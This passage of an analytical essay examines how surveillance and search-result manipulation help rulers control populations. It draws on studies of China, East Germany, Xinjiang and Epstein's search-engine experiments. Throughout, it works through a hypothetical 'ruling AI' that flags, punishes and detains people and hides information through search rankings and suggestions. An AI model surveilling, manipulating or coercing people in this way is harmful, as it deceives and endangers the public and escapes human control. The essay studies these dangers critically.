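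This complicates the contrast between rule by fear and rule by managed information. Guriev and Treisman expect a ruler who shapes beliefs well to need less coercion. Karpa thinks his result supports the opposite view, that surveillance makes information control more effective by showing people that the state can repress them. If so, the empty results page and the stored query in a ruling AI's search engine would reinforce each other. The nurse would find nothing, and because her query was stored, she would also be afraid to ask her cousin for details. Still, questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than conversations between colleagues, and one survey isn't enough to show which view is right in general.

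### Removing organisers

In Xu's theory, a dictator faces a few radical opponents, who would organise a protest, and many moderates, who might join one. If he cannot tell them apart, his best option is to keep the moderates content with welfare, schools and other benefits for everyone. Once he can identify the radicals through surveillance, he can arrest them and save the money. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more targeted repression and fewer public benefits.

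Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties, using the staggered introduction of the Golden Shield, a national police surveillance project. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras in pilot counties, in three waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between counties with a completed system and counties still without one.

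Xu found that surveillance increased both local public security spending and arrests of political activists, and reduced public goods provision. The spending figures end in 2007 and include money for fighting ordinary crime. The arrest figures come from a database with 4,531 usable records of political detentions between 2006 and 2017, or fewer than 400 a year in a country of well over a billion people. The database certainly misses many cases, but even if the true number were many times higher, arrests would directly affect only a tiny share of the population.

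*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether police use of AI reduces unrest. It matches 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area larger than a county, rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

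Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, which police can't control. When protests are breaking out somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether one also happens in a given place. The researchers measured how strongly protest-friendly weather led to unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras combined cut it by half.

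Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, as one would expect if footage is of little use without interpretation. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not suppress it either, so the result probably isn't explained by some places having more modern governments.

The estimate for AI without cameras is only moderately precise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10 percent level. It also measures how unrest responds to a trigger, not how much unrest there is overall. Where police had large stocks of both AI and cameras, unrest in average weather was higher, possibly because they had bought the equipment expecting trouble. The records come from news reports in a heavily censored country, although Beraja and colleagues got similar results for more and less politically sensitive events. They do not claim that China owes its stability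 mainly to AI.

Their study also cannot show how surveillance led to obedience. Facial recognition might frighten people away from protests or let the police detain organisers beforehand, and unrest would fall in either case. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* describes Chinese officials using data to anticipate protests and act first.

### Whether surveillance hides dissent or provokes it

Critics of surveillance can point to a gap in all this evidence. Surveillance might just teach people to hide their grievances, so that the ruler sees calm streets. It might also anger people who were previously indifferent.

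None of these studies can rule out that people hid their discontent. Beraja and colleagues counted events that reached the news, and Xu counted known prisoners. If nurses moved their conversations from a messaging app to a stairwell, both measures would improve for the ruler even though the nurses were as angry as before. This may suit the ruler for a long time, because nurses who only complain in whispers do not close a hospital. The danger for the ruler is that people who pretend to be content (researchers call this preference falsification) may all stop pretending at once.

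The evidence on whether repression provokes dissent is mixed, and timing seems to matter. Xu cites Sullivan's research on police repression in Guatemala. When the government knew enough to attack secret organising repeatedly, it could destroy opposition groups, but when it attacked protests already under way, dissent escalated. Early and accurate surveillance would help a ruler act before protests began. A ruling AI could presumably detect organising earlier than the Guatemalan police did, unless the organisers met without their phones.

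People's reactions also depend on how much surveillance they notice. Xu compared digital surveillance with surveillance by human informers. According to a talk summary published by Rutgers (2022), both deter political participation, and digital surveillance can expand quickly without much resistance because it is unobtrusive. Xu checked his experimental results against a national survey and a natural experiment created by the 2015 explosion in Tianjin.

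Other research suggests that this acceptance depends partly on ignorance. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combines a survey experiment in China with 50 interviews, found that learning about digital control greatly reduced people's positive emotions and slightly increased their negative ones. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents in China. They argue that people weigh a measure's benefits against its risks, and that their reactions depend on how intrusive it is and what they know about the state's intention to control them.

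Knowing about surveillance deters people but also makes them like it less. A ruler could try to keep them vaguely aware of the cameras but ignorant of the details, which might explain why China's government presents surveillance as a matter of safety and convenience. This would be harder to maintain if a ruling AI also punished people often enough to keep their fear realistic.

### What Stasi spying cost

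East Germany provides the best evidence on what happens to a society after decades of control by fear. The Stasi's regional offices had some freedom in deciding how heavily to recruit informers, so neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border could have quite different numbers of them despite being otherwise similar. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares such counties after German reunification.

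In East German counties that had more Stasi informers, people trusted one another and public institutions less, even years after the Stasi was dissolved. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. Lower trust could plausibly reduce income, since it is risky to lend money to a neighbour, or start a business with him, if he may have been reporting on you. Other differences between the counties could still explain some of these results, but comparing counties is much more convincing than comparing East Germany with West Germany, which differed in many other ways.

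These harms may not fully carry over to surveillance by machines. Much of the harm in East Germany presumably came from learning that a friend or colleague could be an informer. Being filmed by a camera involves no betrayal by a friend, so people under digital surveillance might continue to trust each other while distrusting the state. That trust would be less likely if everyone wore a microphone, as in Bostrom's scheme, because the nurse's cousin would then be a kind of informer whether she wanted to be or not. No long-run study exists of a population under AI surveillance, so nobody knows how large these harms would be.

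### What depends on human police and courts

Self-censorship should carry over to a ruling AI more easily than the other effects, because it comes from a person's belief that she is being watched. The nurse gives up her search if she believes the query will count against her, whoever or whatever reads it. But it is uncertain how strongly people would fear an AI. They might find it more frightening than a human official because it never stops watching and they can't bribe it. Or they might doubt that it cares about one nurse's search, especially if nothing has happened to anyone they know.

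Deterrence requires someone to impose the punishment. In the Russian cases, police could identify people from the footage, but officers still had to visit them and a judge had to sentence them. A ruling AI could replace the judge easily enough. It could also impose some penalties remotely, such as stopping the nurse's salary, cancelling her train ticket or locking her out of her bank account. But to detain her, a person or machine would have to physically hold her.

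Removing organisers therefore depends most heavily on people. Even China's highly digital system employs a great many. The Social Science Research Council lists jobs ranging from grid officers and community workers to "key population correction officers", who oversee people such as former prisoners and past protesters. In *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied four urban and rural communities during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the state was using health and travel codes intensively. They warn that focusing on the central state's capacity hides how differently local authorities apply such control.

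AI can reduce the number of people involved in policing. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. But these forces still had plenty of officers, so the change in hiring is weak evidence about whether a state could manage with none.

Human officers can also warn a friend, lose a file or refuse to make an arrest. A ruling AI that depended on them could watch them as closely as it watched the nurses and make the same threats of dismissal or prison. That would work against a few disobedient officers if enough of the others were still willing to arrest them.

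## Whom a surveillance system wrongly flags and whom it misses

Arresting organisers early helps a ruler only if it can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose a surveillance system scores every adult on how likely they are to organise a strike. The nurse gains points for her search and for the phone call with her cousin just before it, and loses some because she has never joined a union. The ruler chooses a threshold and has anyone who scores above it investigated or detained. If the nurse scores above it but had no plans to organise anything, she is a false positive. If a colleague who is planning a walkout scores below it, he is a false negative. Lowering the threshold catches more organisers but also flags more harmless people.

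### Why most of the people flagged are harmless

In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 10,000 are organisers. A surveillance system catches 99% of the organisers and clears 99% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,900 organisers, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,990,000 adults. That is 999,900 people, or about a hundred for every organiser it catches. Although the system is right about 99% of people, under 1% of those it flags are organisers, because organisers are so rare.

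If the system cleared 99.99% of harmless people and still caught 99% of the organisers, it would wrongly flag 9,999 people, and about half of everyone it flagged would be organisers. This would require a better system that wrongly flags a hundredth as many harmless people. Raising the threshold on the old system would clear more harmless people but also miss more organisers. The table below shows how many, assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The second row is the system described above.

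| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9,990 | 10 | 5.9 million | 0.2% |
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 999,900 | 1% |
| High | 8,250 | 1,750 | 9,999 | 45% |
| Very high | 4,600 | 5,400 | 100 | 98% |

Real scores needn't follow bell curves, but the ruler faces some version of this choice whenever the two groups' scores overlap.

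These figures are for a single pass. If the system rescored everyone each month and its mistakes fell on different people each time, it would flag about 11% of harmless adults at least once a year. In practice it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, so the harm would fall on fewer people but be worse for each of them.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, the regime punishes so many harmless people that it provokes a backlash. If it is high, the regime misses opponents, who can then organise. They expect regimes to swing between the two, tightening control at politically sensitive moments and loosening it abruptly when people get angry, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

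The main example is China's health codes. Under the zero-covid policy, a green, yellow or red code could determine whether a person could travel, enter public places or even leave home. The system sent people into quarantine by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In October 2022 banners attacking the surveillance state appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. In November protests against the restrictions broke out in many cities, and demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without words that censors could ban. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of the rules. It also changed its propaganda, suppressed the memory of the protests and punished some of the participants.

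This sequence fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that false positives caused the retreat. The health code was supposed to estimate the risk of infection, not disloyalty, and lockdowns would have angered people even if every red code had been correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention growing economic and administrative strain. One reversal doesn't establish a cycle, either. The protests are better evidence of a blind spot, since a system designed to pick out individuals struggled when many people were frustrated at once.

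A ruler that misses a threat can still keep power if it has enough force in reserve. The Communist Party kept power despite the blind spot. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a much bloodier case in Iran, where the government had installed AI cameras to detect women breaking the dress code. Millions of people still joined the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

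### Xinjiang's policing platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the home region of China's Uyghurs, is a rare chance to see what a political flagging system produces. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends police the names of people to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used and found that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to somebody else. Other grounds for suspicion included using more electricity than normal and often avoiding the front door.

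A leaked official bulletin, translated as Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), reports that the platform named 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together 67 percent of those named. They put 2,096 more under preventive surveillance and recorded 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials thought almost everyone flagged deserved detention or internment, which is about right if one includes the people they could not yet detain.

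The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, or ICIJ, obtained the bulletin along with other secret files. An expert on classified Chinese documents judged them authentic, while China's government called them "pure fabrication and fake news".

Nobody has published how many of the 24,412 were planning violence, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Two other leaks suggest it was very high. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged. The vast majority seem to have been in camps for lawful, non-violent behaviour. Police detained one woman, for example, after she received four calls from a foreign number that turned out to be her sister's. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 percent of the detentions, but did not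 allege that any of those people had committed or plotted violence.

The second leak concerns phones in Urumqi, the regional capital. Police required residents to install an app that compared the files on their phones with a master list of about 50,000 photos, videos and recordings that they considered violent or terrorist. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) reports that the app searched 1.2 million phones over nine months and found matches on about 1,400. Only 4 percent of those phones, or roughly 56, contained files that called for violence. The true number could be higher, because nearly half of the matched phones held files that Human Rights Watch could not identify. However, having a file that calls for violence does not show that the phone's owner was planning an attack.

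The app matched files by their digital signatures, so it probably made almost no mistakes about what was on a phone. It wrongly flagged people because the list of files it searched for included readings of the Quran and a travel programme that mentioned Syria. A more accurate matching program would have flagged the same people. Much of the injustice in Xinjiang therefore came from what the authorities chose to count as a threat, and better AI would not correct that unless the ruler wanted it to.

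The bulletin mentions mistakes in the records, such as residents who had moved away, phones registered in other people's names, and dead people whose identity papers somebody else was using. It orders officials to treat people who were hard to check as "risks within risks".

Xinjiang also suggests that a ruler can set a low threshold and still contain the backlash. *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites credible estimates that up to one million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were held in camps, and the authorities kept control. But this was a minority region in a country where nearly 92 percent of people are Han Chinese. A ruler that treated its whole population this way would have no unaffected majority from which to recruit guards.

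### The red codes of Zhengzhou

In 2022 rural banks in Henan province blocked withdrawals, and depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Several told Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, that their green health codes had turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station. Reports of the number affected range from hundreds (Sixth Tone, *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*) to thousands (The Star, *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors*, 2022), and Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* gives more than 1,000.

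The city's disciplinary authorities found that two officials in its epidemic prevention department had ordered the red codes without authorisation and told three others to carry out the order. The authorities punished all five. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that more depositors found their codes had turned red about three weeks later.

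The red codes kept many people away, according to the political scientist Patricia Thornton, but several thousand depositors still gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of China's central bank that summer. Police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

As Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, this case shows how political manipulation damages a system's legitimacy, but it doesn't illustrate the arithmetic of rare threats, because nobody had to predict anything. The codes were false only about infection. The officials presumably had the names of people with frozen accounts, and many of these people really were on their way to protest.

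A list of people with a known grievance makes surveillance much easier. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people a state already suspects. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* mentions reports that Moscow police use the technology to arrest people who may be on their way to a demonstration. The calibration dilemma is hardest to escape when the next organiser has no record, frozen account or previous arrest.

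### Whether a more capable AI escapes the dilemma

A ruler with capable AI could investigate the people it flagged in stages instead of detaining them all. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) lists automated decision-making without human intervention among the features that set current AI apart from older technology, and a ruler could use it for these investigations. In the base-rate example, the first pass flags about a million people. An AI could read those people's messages closely, which would take little work compared with watching everyone. If this second check were also 99% accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 9,801 organisers and 9,999 others. A third such check would leave about 9,700 organisers and 100 others. The ruler would have missed only about 300 organisers, and about 99% of the people it detained would be organisers.

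Human officials in Xinjiang could not investigate like this. One told Human Rights Watch that they would never have finished their verification tasks if they had taken them all seriously. An AI would not get tired. The claim by Anastasopoulos and Lian that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events seems too strong, because processing power can change the result if it produces new evidence about each person.

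The result of the staged calculation depends heavily on the checks making unrelated errors. A labour historian who reads about strikes all day and writes to union members might look like an organiser in her searches, messages and contacts. Suppose a tenth of the harmless people flagged in the first pass were like her and would fail every later check too. About 100,000 harmless people would still be flagged after the third check, and only 9% of everyone still flagged would be organisers. So the rarity of real threats is a smaller problem for a capable AI than for a crude system, but how much smaller depends on how many harmless people look like organisers in all the data.

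A ruler indifferent to suffering might not bother with the later checks. In Xinjiang, official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was useful to the state because not knowing whether they were safe made people afraid.

Indiscriminate punishment does eventually weaken deterrence. The nurse with the leaflets, who weighed a $40,000 loss against a $2,000 gain, risks dismissal even if she stays at home. If the police trace half of all leafleters but also dismiss 1% of harmless people, leafleting raises her risk by 49 percentage points and her expected loss by $19,600, so she still stays at home. Leafleting would be worth the risk only if the police dismissed more than 45% of harmless people, because it would then add less than $2,000 to her expected loss. A cruel ruler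 could therefore tolerate many false positives before deterrence failed, unless anger made people willing to take the risk sooner.

Detaining everyone flagged also prevents the ruler from finding out how accurate its system is. If the nurse is in a camp, nobody will learn whether she would have organised a strike. A ruling AI could leave some flagged people free at random and watch what they did, but some of them might be real organisers.

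Organisers would also adapt. Anastasopoulos and Lian invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If searching for "strike" raises someone's score, organisers will stop searching for it, and the remaining searches will come mostly from curious nurses. The ruler can treat evasion itself as suspicious, as Xinjiang's platform did when it flagged people who repeatedly switched off their phones, but that rule also flags people whose phones have bad batteries. A capable AI might notice new code words within hours, and it could keep its criteria secret. Whether the organisers or the ruler would win is hard to say, and the answer may differ between a national movement, which has to reach strangers, and six colleagues who have known each other for years.

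A surveillance system has the most difficulty with intentions that people have not yet formed. Suppose a pay cut would give each of 500,000 hospital workers a 2% chance of leading a walkout. An AI might correctly predict about 10,000 leaders without being able to identify them, since the workers don't know themselves. Detaining all 500,000 would close the hospitals. Many of the people who held up blank paper in November 2022 had probably not planned to protest a week earlier. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, regards people's unpredictability as the Party's lasting weakness, especially when officials blunder and cause economic or personal distress. A ruling AI could still leave pay alone, or wait for the first meeting and break it up quickly, without predicting who the leaders would be.

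### Which mistakes a ruling AI would remove

These failures have different causes, and a ruling AI would not remove all of them. The depositors in Zhengzhou suffered because local officials misused a system they controlled. In Xinjiang, the official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that quotas had led his colleagues to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy, and accuse them of extremism. An AI that gave the orders itself and let no human alter a health code or fill a quota could prevent both kinds of failure. It would also have less trouble with local officials who distort data to please their superiors, though it might have to check that the AI systems working under it did not do the same.

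The AI could still turn people's health codes red to stop a protest, and nobody could punish it. When two officials in Zhengzhou did this, it counted as abuse, but under the AI it would be policy. The AI could also keep definitions of a threat broad enough to put people in camps for studying the Quran. It would misread the evidence less often than a tired police officer, but it would still flag the labour historian and miss the nurse who has not yet decided to strike.

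Removing human officials would also remove a source of mercy. The same Xinjiang official said he and his colleagues later stopped marking many people as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they visited him and asked whether he had just been working in his fields. When he said yes, they entered that in the app and left. The official wasn't sure whether they did this from conscience or exhaustion.

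## How the order of search results changes opinions

A surveillance system will have difficulty identifying a nurse who has not yet decided to strike, but a ruler might influence her decision through what she reads. Search engines, social media feeds and chatbots are gatekeepers, meaning that they control which information people see first or at all. Researchers have measured how much these systems can change opinions, most often by showing people biased search results and asking how they would vote.

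### Where a search engine can hide a page

Long before the nurse types anything, the search engine uses a program called a crawler to follow links across the web and copy the pages it finds. It then builds an index that, like the index of a book, lists the pages on which each word appears. As the nurse types, the search engine suggests ways to complete her query. When she presses enter, it looks up the matching pages, ranks them and often writes a short answer above the list.

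A ruler could hide the strike at any of these steps. The crawler could skip the union's website, or visit so rarely that the strike ends before any page about it reaches the index. The search engine could also delist a page, removing it from the results altogether. *The SEO effect* explains that commercial search engines already do this to sites that cheat to rank higher, until the owners fix the problem. The search engine could instead demote the page, which keeps it in the results but moves it down. When the nurse types "hospital st", the search engine could suggest "hospital staff parking" instead of "hospital strike", and its written answer could describe the other city's hospitals without mentioning the walkout.

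A page can lose most of its readers when a search engine moves it down the results. Robert Epstein, a psychologist, and Ronald Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, a 2015 paper that Epstein reprinted in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The first page of results received 91.5% of the clicks, and the top result alone received 32.5%. The last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page. If position alone explains that difference, a page that drops from the last place on the first page to the first place on the second loses about 58% of its clicks.

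### Why people rarely notice an absence

A results page gives no sign of what the search engine left out. The nurse is suspicious only because her cousin told her about the strike. A colleague who hadn't heard about it would see ordinary hospital news and have no reason to think anything was missing.

Even a suspicious user has trouble confirming that something is missing, because it's possible that nobody wrote about the strike or that the crawler has not found the page yet. Comparing results with a friend may not settle the question, since a search engine can show different people different results. Epstein and Robertson argue that regulators would have the same problem, because selected users could see biased rankings while regulators saw fair ones. The company could also explain any pattern regulators did find as the normal working of its algorithm.

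Participants in Information Matters' *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) regarded search suggestions as the output of an opaque system and wanted tools to block or filter the inappropriate ones. Those tools would let users remove suggestions they disliked, but wouldn't reveal any that the search engine had withheld.

### The search engine manipulation effect

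Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. They built a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which looked and worked much like Google but let them control the order of the results. The first four experiments used the 2010 contest for prime minister of Australia between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. For these, they recruited Americans, who knew almost nothing about either candidate.

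Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and said which one they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, which gave everyone access to the same 30 real web pages on five pages of results. One group saw the pages ordered from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw an order that favoured neither. Afterwards, participants rated the candidates again and said which one they would now vote for.

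The main measure is what Epstein and Robertson call vote manipulation power, or VMP. If *x* people in the biased groups chose the candidate favoured by their search results before searching, and *x′* people did so afterwards, then

VMP = (*x′* − *x*) / *x*.

In the first experiment, 8 of the 34 people in the pro-Gillard group chose Gillard before searching and 22 did afterwards. In the pro-Abbott group, the number choosing Abbott rose only from 23 to 24. Across both groups, the number choosing the candidate favored by their search results rose from 31 to 46, so the VMP is 15/31, or 48.4%.

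The favoured candidates gained 15 votes among 68 people, or 22 in every 100, so a VMP of 48.4% doesn't mean that 48.4% of people changed their minds. Later descriptions sometimes blur this difference. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a more recent paper from Epstein's group, summarises the 2015 results as a shift in the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters. The 80% was the VMP of one subgroup, moderate Republicans. If they were evenly split at first, it would correspond to a net gain of 40 votes per 100 people.

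The table gives the results of all five experiments, except for the neutral groups in the first four. The Indian experiment had no neutral group.

| Experiment | Favoured candidate's votes before | Votes after | VMP | Net gain per 100 people | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 31 of 68 | 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22 | 75% |
| San Diego, light mask | 30 of 68 | 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 28 | 85% |
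| San Diego, stronger mask | 30 of 68 | 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16 | 100% |
| United States, online, stronger mask | 701 of 1,400 | 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 19 | 91.4% |
| India, during the 2014 election | 728 of 2,150 | 805 of 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

The "mask" was meant to make the bias less obvious. In the second experiment, Epstein and Robertson swapped the fourth result with the 27th, so that one of the six results on the first page favoured the other candidate. In the third and fourth experiments, they swapped the third result with the 28th. Each San Diego experiment had only 102 participants, so the differences between them may be due to chance. The online experiment, with 2,100 people, is much more reliable, and the effect was still large with the stronger mask.

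The bias was probably less well hidden than the awareness figures suggest. To avoid planting the idea of bias, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants, and they counted people as aware only if their written comments also mentioned bias. Some people may have noticed the bias without being bothered by it. In the online experiment, the 120 people counted as aware had a higher VMP (45.0%) than the rest (36.3%). Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better.

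### What a warning changes

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people from 39 countries, most of them Americans. They used the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. The VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%.

A second set of participants saw a banner above the results warning that the rankings favoured one candidate, and the VMP fell to 22.1%. A third set saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured, which reduced the VMP to 13.8%. The labels also led people to click on results further down the list. Only an order that alternated between the candidates prevented the effect completely.

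According to the paper's counts of individual votes, 182 of the 800 people in the biased groups switched to the favoured candidate when there was no warning, 29 switched away and 589 didn't change their vote. In the neutral group, 91 of 400 people switched, in both directions. About a quarter of people changed their vote in either case, so the biased ranking mainly affected which way people switched rather than how many did.

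Warnings also changed the link between noticing the bias and being swayed by it. Without a warning, people who noticed the bias had a much higher VMP than those who didn't, as in 2015, but with a banner alone, their VMP was somewhat lower. Noticing a slant may not protect people unless somebody tells them that it is a reason for distrust. A ruling AI would be very unlikely to put such a banner on its own search engine, but a foreign broadcaster or a colleague might give people the same warning.

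### Leaving out unwelcome suggestions

A gatekeeper can influence people before they see any results, through the queries it suggests. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, a white paper by Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), reported that negative suggestions draw far more clicks than neutral or positive ones. If a search engine offers "Gillard scandal" as a completion, many undecided people will choose it and read about scandals. If it removes the negative suggestions for Gillard and keeps those for Abbott, more people will read bad things about Abbott.

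The full study came out in 2024. According to a passage quoted in The Minnesota Sun's *Study Suggests Big Tech Can Influence Flocks of Undecided Voters* (2024), suppressing negative suggestions for one candidate can turn an even split among undecided voters into "more than a 90/10 split". A rise from 50% to 90% is a VMP of 80%, about twice what the large ranking experiments found. That is a large effect for such a small intervention, and it deserves more caution than the ranking result, which a large study involving an outside team has replicated. People who already know what they want to look up can also ignore the suggestions and finish typing.

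Search suggestions are especially useful to a ruler who wants to hide a strike. A nurse who hasn't heard about the strike will rarely search for it unless something prompts her. The ruler can remove the suggestion without removing any pages, so she has no missing results to notice.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics of the first experiments pointed out that the participants knew almost nothing about the candidates. *Research in India suggests Google search results can influence an election*, a 2014 news report, describes the Indian experiment that followed. Epstein and Robertson recruited undecided voters who had not yet voted in the national election and knew Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi well. The order of search results still shifted votes, but much less, with a net gain of 3.6 votes per 100 people instead of 19. Familiarity probably explains part of the drop. In the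 American online experiment, vote manipulation power (VMP) was about half as large among people who said they were familiar with the candidates as among those who weren't.

Epstein and Robertson reply that a better-designed manipulation would have done more. When they hired an Indian consultant midway through the experiment to improve the rankings, the VMP rose from 9.5% to 12.3%, although the margins of error overlap. They also note that it rises from 10.6% to 19.8% without 56 people who reacted against the bias. This second argument is weak because, as the arithmetic shows, it leaves out everyone who abandoned the favoured candidate but still counts everyone who moved towards him. As Epstein and Robertson suggest, a search engine with detailed profiles might predict how some of these people would react and show them something else, but the experimenters identified them only after they had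 reacted.

All the participants were also undecided, so the results don't apply to people with firm views. Epstein and Robertson answer that undecided voters often determine close elections. In the nurse's hospital, the equivalent would be colleagues who haven't decided whether to strike. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) found that biased results also moved undecided people's opinions on topics outside politics.

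Another objection is that people saw biased results in only one sitting. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect may be short-lived, but they expect weeks of repeated exposure to strengthen it. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a later paper by Epstein's group, found that the shifts grew as people saw more content with the same bias. This supports their expectation over the course of an experiment, but leaves open what happens over months, when people also have time to forget, argue or learn something else.

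Finally, the participants had no rival sources. The 2017 instructions asked them not to use any other search engine during the experiment. The researchers had also deliberately chosen the most biased pages they could find. Partly for these reasons, Epstein and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how much ranking bias can influence undecided voters who search online. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson had expected a company to achieve a higher VMP than they did in India. The later, more cautious judgement fits the evidence better for a country with a free press, but the earlier one may still be right for a ruler who can keep adjusting the results and silence competing sources.

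Epstein and Robertson cite a real-world study of a biased source with competitors. The conservative television channel Fox News became available in different American towns at different times, and it shifted an estimated 0.4% to 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. Television and search engines differ in many ways, but this figure suggests that effects found in a closed experiment are much smaller outside it.

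### Epstein's claims about real elections

The experiments show that a biased ranking can change how people say they would vote. Epstein has gone much further, telling the Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. In *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* (Epstein, 2016), he wrote that Google had probably been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections for several years.

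For these claims to be true, Google's results must have favoured one side, enough undecided voters must have seen them, and the effect on those voters must have been about as strong as in the laboratory. Epstein and Robertson's own formula for the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn shows how much depends on the assumptions. In a two-candidate race, the margin is

*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP,

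where *i* is the proportion of voters with internet access and *u* is the proportion of those who are undecided. With 80% online, 10% undecided and a VMP of 25%, a search engine could overturn a lead of 2 percentage points. With the 10.6% from India, the lead falls to about 0.85 points. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* objects that this kind of estimate treats every undecided voter as equally easy to influence, and that many voters don't look up candidates on a search engine at all.

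The 25% claim seems to rest on a similar calculation. According to the 2015 paper, nearly a quarter of national elections end with margins under 3%. That is a reason to think a search engine could affect many elections, but it isn't evidence that any search engine has done so.

Epstein has some evidence of bias. His testimony includes screenshots from 2016 in which Google offered no negative search suggestions for Clinton, and his team has since collected millions of search results and other items from volunteers' computers. But screenshots can't show why a suggestion is missing, and a filter against insulting suggestions might have removed some with no political purpose. Even proof of bias would not show how many votes it changed.

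Google responded in 2014 that changing its approach to favour a candidate would undermine people's trust in its results. Sceptics likewise argued that search companies have strong incentives to avoid even the appearance of manipulation. A ruling AI would not face the same incentives, since its users could not switch to a competitor and no regulator could punish it. It might still care about trust, because a search engine has little influence if nobody believes its results.

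### One answer instead of a list

Chatbots and AI summaries replace the list of search results with a single text. This text can leave out opposing pages that a reader could have found by scrolling down the list, so the reader doesn't even see their titles.

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared biased search results with and without an answer box, a short reply shown above the results. The vote manipulation power (VMP), which is the percentage increase in people choosing the favored candidate after searching, was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But people with the box clicked on 21% fewer results. A box that repeats the slant of the results below it may therefore persuade few additional people, but make people less likely to come across a different view.

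AI summaries can shift opinions on their own. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. The summaries moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 60th. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

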